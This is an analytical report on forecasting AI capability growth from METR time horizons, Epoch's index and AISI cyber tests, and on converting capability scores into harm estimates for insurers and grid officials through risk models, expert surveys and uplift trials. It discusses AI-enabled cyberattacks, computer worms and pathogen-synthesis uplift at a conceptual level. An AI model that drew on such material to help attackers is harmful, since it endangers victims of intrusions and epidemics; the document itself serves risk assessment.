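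The index gives each model a single ability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on its ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, through the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses. Epoch fits all these numbers together to best reproduce the recorded scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 95% on an old test and 40% on a new one, while model B was tested only on the new one and scores 70%. B then ranks above A, and the fit can also be used to estimate B's score on the old test. Epoch requires at least four benchmark scores per model, according to its 2025 impact report.

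Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, set at 150. In Epoch's data to the summer of 2026, the record was 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, came out. Models without that training had gained six points a year.

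If this linear growth continued for another year, the record would reach about 176.5. But nobody can say what a model with that score could do, whereas a time horizon of 100 hours at least brings a kind of job to mind.

### Tests of one dangerous skill

The official's main interest is whether models can break into computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with its own time horizon, using tasks in which a model must find and exploit a security weakness. AISI uses an 80% success rate instead of 50% and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a cybersecurity expert 16 minutes.

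In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives no new doubling time because it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The test was also nearly too easy to measure further gains. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

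AISI also runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over in a long series of steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Neither network had active defenders, and the attacker started inside both.

A jump like this could easily fail to show up in a general index. AISI describes the April 2026 results as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. On Epoch's index, however, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, only 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier. That is close to the 1.9 points or so expected over seven weeks at 14 points a year. Epoch's data have no score for Mythos Preview. Part of AISI's jump may come from the test itself, since a few extra successes near the top of a scale can change the measured horizon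 a lot, but the results on the ranges suggest that much of the jump was real.

The index dilutes such jumps by design. In a plain average of 40 tests, a rise from 20% to 80% on one test adds only 1.5 points. Epoch's method is more complex, but it still gives each model a single ability score, so a leap in one skill mostly shows up as a benchmark that fits the curve badly.

Narrow tests have the opposite weakness of covering only dangers that people already fear. AISI's cyber tasks would not detect it if a model became very good at persuading a power company's staff to reveal their passwords, or at designing a pathogen. A general index partly makes up for this, because a model that improves at most things has probably improved at a few that nobody tests. A rise in the index is therefore a sensible signal to repeat the narrow tests and look for new ones to write.

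### Projecting the trend over a policy year

If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, its value after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months. Starting from 27 hours, a year of growth gives:

27 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

27 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 90 hours

The first line uses METR's doubling time from November 2026 and gives nearly seven 40-hour weeks of work. The second uses METR's estimate from March 2025 and gives a little over two weeks.

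An insurer who sells a one-year policy today sets the price before finding out which projection is more accurate. The policy also covers the early months, when the two projections are still close together, so their average horizons differ less than their year-end horizons. The average horizon over the year is H₀ × (G − 1)/ln G, where G is the growth factor for the whole year. This average is 106 hours at the faster rate and 52 at the slower one, a factor of two, compared with a factor of three at the end of the year. If the insurer can revise its terms after six months, the projections will have reached only 86 and 49 hours by then, and new measurements should help to show which is more accurate.

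A twofold gap in the horizon could affect the kind of work clients hand over to models before the policy ends. At the slower rate, models would reach a 270-hour horizon 23 months from now, almost a year after the policy expires. The gap in claims need not be twofold, because claims depend on how clients use the models.

The projections differ by a factor of nine after two years and a factor of 29 after three. The formula is therefore of little use to an official planning grid defences over several years, unless the doubling time is known quite precisely.

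### What breaks a projection

The doubling time depends heavily on which models go into the fit. METR's January 2026 update gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Projected from the same 27 hours, its published estimates spread widely:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 90 hours |
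| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 190 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 460 hours |

A shorter window detects a change in slope sooner, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual release can skew the estimate. AISI checked for this by leaving out one model at a time, and its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0. This check shows whether the past trend depends on a single model, but not whether it will continue, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later broke the trend.

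The slope may also keep changing, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, a year holds 3.8 doublings instead of 3.3, and 27 hours grows to about 390. Small differences in this assumption matter a great deal over longer periods. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that in one well-known forecasting model, the equivalent setting can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

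Capability measures don't always change slope at the same time. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from their trend while Epoch's index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December 2026 that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

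Changing the tasks can change the trend too. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. Combining measurements from different task sets is even riskier. Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours on the older tasks in February 2026, and the best public models measured 27 hours on the new ones in November. A line drawn between those two measurements would give a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure.

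METR had to write new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the newest models. It warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours on the older set were unreliable, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Long tasks are expensive to write and time, so there is least evidence at the task lengths needed to measure the newest models.

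Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated doubling time less than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the forecast by a little over four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger workers on the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well. Published uncertainty bands can leave out this kind of error. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects METR's trend towards tasks that take a working year, notes that its bands cover the variation among models but not the uncertainty in METR's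 sample of tasks.

For the accountants' insurer, the 50% success rate is probably the biggest problem. No firm would let a system draft tax returns if it got half of them wrong. An earlier version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If the fitted curve kept that shape at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, and 27 hours would shrink to eight minutes. The eight-minute estimate is unreliable because METR's curve has only two parameters and does not fit high success rates separately.

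METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives the same number, because a model that passed all 300 could still fail up to 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so. That is reasonable, but it extrapolates from 80% to higher reliability levels, which matter more to insurers and which nobody has measured.

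The average also doesn't show how results vary between tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to insurers because if the model fails a task every time, the failure is likely to affect every client who gives it that task.

Outside testers also cannot see everything. METR's November estimates cover public models, and a developer with an unreleased model 3.6 months ahead of the trend would have twice the public time horizon. METR does not test every public model, and each evaluation takes at least a week or two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even when Anthropic gave METR inside access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details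 could help other developers. AISI's token limit also hides some capability. On its cyber ranges, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times what the narrow tests allow, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens could get more out of a model than the trend line shows.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Time horizons have grown faster than METR's first trend predicted. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. With a doubling time of seven months, it would have reached seven hours by November 2026, but METR measured 27, nearly four times that, and on harder tasks. The original paper also projected that models would reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in 2030. In a January 2026 note, METR said the paper had done well on this projection. The 2030 date now looks too late, since even the old doubling time would take models from 27 hours to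 167 by the middle of 2028.

Others overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have led to an eight-hour horizon by August. METR initially measured GPT-5, released that month, at two hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, but only to a doubling time of about 135 days.

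Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, has published the most precise test of such projections. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between about 15 and 40 hours. About five weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March revision. The harder tasks may explain some of that, since a model can score a shorter horizon on them without being any less capable. Still, a single noisy reading seems to have led an experienced forecaster to abandon a fairly accurate forecast.

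Forecasts of the consequences of AI capability have moved even more. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, the most bullish of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work to a degree they had not expected so soon.

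The numerical forecasts of time horizons were too high or too low by up to a factor of four, over periods of less than two years. There are too few of them, and they differ too much from one another, to calculate a reliable error rate. But an insurer who took 270 hours as the central estimate for next year and allowed for the same error would have to plan for anything from about 70 hours to more than 1,000.

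## From a capability score to an estimate of harm

If METR's latest trend holds, the longest time horizon a year from now will be about 270 hours. The underwriter cannot turn that into a number of claims, or the official into the probability of an attack on the power grid, because time horizons and benchmark scores include no information about attackers, victims or financial losses.

Estimating harm from a capability score requires a risk model, which is an explicit chain of steps from a capability to a harm, with a number for each step. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a weak test result means that an AI model is safe, or whether a strong result means that it is too dangerous, as Halstead and Righetti point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). Developers often do without a risk model anyway. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson,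 Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the limits that AI companies set for cyber risk and found that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios.

A risk model can also show when capabilities that seem tolerable separately are dangerous together, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Suppose an attacker has to get into a network and then move through it, with a 10% chance of success at each stage. Then 1% of attacks succeed. If a new AI model triples both chances to 30%, the overall success rate rises ninefold, to 9%.

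### The misuse formula

For misuse, a simple risk model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage. Now suppose AI draws in half as many criminals again, lets each of them make twice as many attempts, and raises the success rate by half:

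| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 20 | × 2 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | none |
| Expected yearly harm | $10 million | $45 million | × 4.5 |

Benchmarks come closest to measuring the probability of success. A forecaster who adjusted only that factor would expect $15 million a year instead of $45 million. The rest of the increase depends on how many people want to attack and how much of their time AI saves, and no test of an AI model can measure either.

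The factors are often little better than guesses, and their errors multiply. Suppose each of the four could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. Measured in doublings, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four twofold errors come to √4 = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4. The $45 million estimate then becomes a range of about $11 million to $180 million. If all four errors go in the same direction, they come to four doublings, or a factor of 16, and the range is about $3 million to $720 million.

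Errors in the four estimates may well go in the same direction. Someone who overestimates how much AI helps hackers will probably also overestimate how many people take up hacking, how fast they work and how often they succeed. The factors also affect one another. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead victims to spend more on defence. Estimating each factor separately leaves out these reactions unless the modeller adds them.

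### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made one of the first systematic attempts to fill in the formula. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. They built each one in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario that combines a type of attacker, a target and a method.
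2. Break it down into the four factors of the misuse formula.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Pick benchmarks whose scores might indicate how far AI would change each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of yearly damage.

The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Two would interest the official because they involve sabotage of electricity companies. In the larger of these, about a million customers lose power. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so if AI raises the risk in most of the nine, that is weak evidence about cybercrime in general.

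The scenario they studied most closely is ransomware against small firms. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money. The baseline estimate is:

10 gangs × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities that each step in an attack succeeds. The modellers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running its own code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of reaching other machines and 80% of carrying out the encryption. Those five probabilities multiply to 11%, and four easier steps bring the figure down to 6.4%. The damage is about $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for ransom, assuming that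 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

Even this baseline, which leaves AI out, is uncertain. The security firm Sophos reported that the average ransom payment, across companies of all sizes, halved from $2 million to $1 million in one year. Data on how often each step succeeds are rare because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, chose two, and tied each factor to one of them. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that researchers had reported for rewards. Some of the matches are poor. For example, they matched ransom negotiation to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but neither benchmark includes anything like negotiation. They acknowledge that the size of a ransom may have little to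 do with either score.

The experts also needed a description of the AI system that was easier to picture than a percentage. Murray and colleagues ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and described a system by the hardest task it could do, assuming it could do all the easier ones too. The best BountyBench agent they knew of had detected five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had done only two of those and three much harder ones.

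#### The panel and the simulation

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. A typical question asked how likely the gang would be to gain administrator rights if its AI system could do every task up to a certain one. The experts answered with the figure they thought most likely and a plausible range around it, and said how sure they were that the range contained the right answer. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had 50 estimates to make.

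Since this takes weeks or months, the human panel estimated only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with the human panel's.

The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution of yearly damage. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges, so a pessimistic expert's estimates are combined with each other and not with those of more optimistic experts. This captures some of the tendency for errors in different factors to go in the same direction.

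#### What came out

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for amateur phishing and fell for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated specialists predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another cause of the fall was that the specialists often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Estimated damage rose again for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks.

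None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This result weakens the idea that AI mainly lets criminals attempt more of the same attacks, but most of the evidence for the result comes from simulated specialists.

For small-firm ransomware, the simulated specialists' most likely figure was $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 and $196 million with AI that had mastered both benchmarks. The 90% range for the first figure runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200, so the difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about either. The $103 million figure is close to the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI had no effect, because the baseline is a plain multiplication and the $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose average is much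 higher.

The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the eight models without a human panel could badly underestimate the harm.

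The humans also disagreed among themselves, mostly about quantities, and their estimates spread further apart as the AI system became more capable. When estimating the number of attackers, some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. The LockBit group, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. They also disagreed sharply about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be any good at extracting a ransom.

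A few answers suggest that the task was too hard. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Another's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first. This is sensible, but the simulated specialists' bias also distorts comparisons between scenarios unless it is about the same size in each. The models' "current" AI also predates Claude Mythos Preview by six months.

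### Forecasting harm if a capability arrives

Researchers can describe a capability and ask how much harm would follow if AI systems had it, instead of asking about each link in a chain. Halstead and Righetti did this for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They looked at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data and could do widespread economic damage.

Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread in 2017 and did roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both used attack code from the US National Security Agency, and both appeared within two months of a group called the Shadow Brokers leaking it that April. Halstead and Righetti infer that the hard part of making such a worm is an "elite exploit", meaning code that takes control of a computer remotely, with high privileges and without the victim doing anything, and that works on more than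 10 million systems. They think slightly different versions of the two worms could have done about $100 billion of damage. WannaCry, for instance, contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours.

They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in waves between July 2025 and January 2026. Each wave had only 17 to 21 respondents. After reading a draft of the study, the respondents forecast the damage in 2026 under two assumptions. Under the first, AI made no further progress. Under the second, an AI model enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and anyone could download it without safeguards.

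The second assumption is drastic. The survey put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If the assumption applies to them, 2,500 to 25,000 of them would gain an ability that most of them now lack.

Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk using attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage per attack. This method gave an increase of about $1–10 billion a year, with wide uncertainty, but it counted only the first major attack.

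To use the result, the official also needs the probability that the capability will be available. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a $10 billion attack is 5% without the capability and 15% with it. If the capability has a 20% chance of being available, the overall risk is:

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%

If that chance rises to 80%, the overall risk rises to 13%. Capability tests are useful because they give direct evidence of whether the condition has been met, and the official doesn't have to ask the experts about harm again each time a model comes out.

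The median expert in the survey expected the capability to arrive in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Claude Mythos Preview is so much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They don't think the condition has been met, since no version without strong safeguards is public. The median respondents thought that keeping such a model behind safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before open release, but respondents disagreed widely on how much.

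The Forecasting Research Institute had already used a similar design for biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections against misuse of AI models, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists on the test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

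If the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people rises by 1.2 percentage points, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year. Nobody can check this forecast against events within a useful time. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a yearly probability of 1.5%.

The biological forecast's main weakness is its test, because answering troubleshooting questions is very different from making a pathogen. Murray and colleagues describe related work by Righetti that uses a condition closer to the harm, such as AI enabling an extra 10% of science undergraduates to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza. Testing whether that condition holds would require laboratory trials with novices.

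### Pricing accidents from system tests

The accountants' insurer is mostly worried about accidents, so it needs to count tasks and failures instead of attackers and attempts. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests of each client's system when setting premiums, and they treat the results as "quasi-actuarial data". The insurer would then adjust the premium for the system's specifications and safeguards, the client's sector, and accumulation risk, the chance that one fault will hit many clients at once.

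For the accountants, the expected cost would be:

tasks per year × failure rate in tests × share of failures that lead to a claim × cost per claim

Suppose the firm's AI system drafts 5,000 tax returns a year. Testers give it 400 realistic returns and find errors in four, a failure rate of 1%. If one error in five gets past the staff and leads to a claim, and each claim costs $2,000, the expected cost is 5,000 × 1% × 20% × $2,000 = $20,000 a year.

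With only four errors, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%, which puts the expected cost between about $5,000 and $51,000. Getting within 5% of the true rate would take about 1,080 errors, the same as the number of claims needed earlier, or 108,000 test returns at a 1% failure rate. Unlike an insurer, who has to wait for claims, testers can run more cases whenever they like.

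The 20% estimate is harder to improve because it depends on how carefully the staff check the returns and how readily clients complain, which can't be learned by testing the AI system alone. An insurer could start with the corresponding figure for human errors, but staff might check a machine's work more or less carefully than a colleague's.

An expected cost is not yet a premium, because the insurer also has to survive bad years. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give an explicit formula:

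premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a margin on the expected loss, and λ sets the charge for extreme losses. With an expected loss of $20,000 and θ at 0.4, the expected loss plus margin is $28,000. If losses in the worst 5% of cases average $200,000 and λ is 0.05, the charge for extreme losses adds $10,000, for a premium of $38,000. Two systems with the same failure rate can therefore cost different amounts to insure, for example, if one makes only small mistakes while the other occasionally deletes a client's records.

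Xu and colleagues argue that whether an AI system passes or fails a task is a poor basis for an insurance premium, because it leaves out the value of what the system could damage and whether the policy would pay. The same model might be harmless when it can only read files but ruinous when it can move money. They propose setting the price by combining a log of the agent's actions, with more weight on irreversible ones, with what the client stands to lose.

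In a simulated set of policies, their method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. This result is less impressive because the researchers also wrote the rules that generated the losses it had to predict. Given one dangerous run and one safe one from 5,000 logs of coding agents at work, their risk score would rank the dangerous run as riskier about 64% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance.

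Tests of a single client's system also can't show how many other clients' systems would fail on the same day. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at an upstream AI provider. For catastrophes such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, they suggest other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Test-based pricing could help the underwriter with tax returns fairly soon, but it would be of little use to the official.

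### What expert judgement adds and hides

No data set links benchmark scores to numbers of attacks, so someone has to estimate the link by judgement. A controlled trial could measure some of it by giving hackers the same task with and without AI. But researchers can't recruit a hostile state's best hackers or test AI systems that don't exist yet.

Writing the judgements down lets officials see where experts disagree. In the ransomware study, the experts argued more about how many new gangs would form than about whether AI helps a gang break in. Police and intelligence agencies can look into how many gangs are forming, but an overall rating of "high risk" would not have shown them what to investigate. Murray and colleagues also point out that numerical estimates can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded damage hardly changes, its builders know they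 have to revise it.

It is less clear that breaking the problem into parts produces a better total. Narrow questions are easier to answer and leave less room for experts to imagine different scenarios. But an expert who forecasts total damage directly can allow for attackers and defenders reacting to each other, which a simple product of factors leaves out. Halstead and Righetti used both approaches and got results of broadly the same order of magnitude. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though everyone surveyed had read the same draft report, including its history and its argument about elite exploits.

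A median can also make a group look more certain than it is. In the worm study, the typical expert, the typical superforecaster and the researchers roughly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. People who disagree about such factors can reach similar estimates of the risk because their differences happen to cancel out. Better information about one factor would then make their estimates diverge.

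The published ranges almost entirely leave out uncertainty about whether the model describes the right danger. The worm study covers only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* reports on a laboratory prototype that adapts as it spreads, whereas older worms could only follow their designers' instructions. The prototype ran in an isolated virtual environment and threatens nobody, but even exact values for every number in the worm study would not give forecasters an estimate for this kind of attack.

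Better capability tests would reduce the uncertainty only modestly. In the example with four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, the total was uncertain by a factor of 4. Even if a perfect test removed all doubt about the probability of success, the other three factors would leave the total uncertain by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

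## Whether test scores reflect what systems do in practice

Most of these estimates start from what an AI system can do in a test, so they are useful only if the system, or a person using it, can do much the same thing outside the test. The official needs to know whether a model that can take over AISI's simulated networks could also break into a real power company. The accountants' insurer needs to know whether a system that does well on test returns will do as well on real ones.

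Forecasters can't tell from recorded harm alone how much damage AI enables people to do, because many people who could do damage don't want to. If scores on hacking tests doubled and attacks did not increase, the models might be no better at real hacking, or they might be much better but not yet available to criminals. Trials avoid this problem by giving people a task and counting how many complete it with and without AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI improves what a person can achieve.

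### Novices in a biology laboratory

The troubleshooting test in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological survey was the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to large language models raised novices' accuracy across a range of computer-based biology tests from about 5% with only the internet to over 17%.

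Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether this carries over to physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

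Only four people with models did so, and five without. The contrast with the computer-based tests is large:

| Measure | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, average score | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory, success rate | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks, success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

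The trial had nine successes in total, too few to conclude much about the full sequence. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

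There are signs of a smaller benefit. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. Those with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

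Expert forecasts of the trial's success rates were also too high. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. At that rate, about 21 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, but only four did. The forecasters may still have been right that models roughly double the success rate, since that is within the trial's interval, but they badly underestimated how hard the work is. Risk models that rely on similar panels could easily overestimate an attacker's chances in the same way.

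Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, identifies this as a cause of the trial's result. Some people had instead taken the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice.

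Their clearest evidence comes from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. This low rate made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Those 29 may have been the more capable participants, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

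Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That seems likely, but good advice is only part of what a novice needs, and the reanalysis included no new laboratory work. The earlier trial now offers little reassurance about current models, but it is not evidence that they are dangerous.

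### Software developers with and without AI

METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

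METR had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and it worried that readers would take the trial to mean that AI tools are useless (METR, 2025). The two findings are compatible because the time-horizon tasks are self-contained and a program scores them, whereas the developers in the trial were working on large projects that they knew well. Such developers have less to gain from a quick first draft, and they have to check that the AI's code fits the rest of the project.

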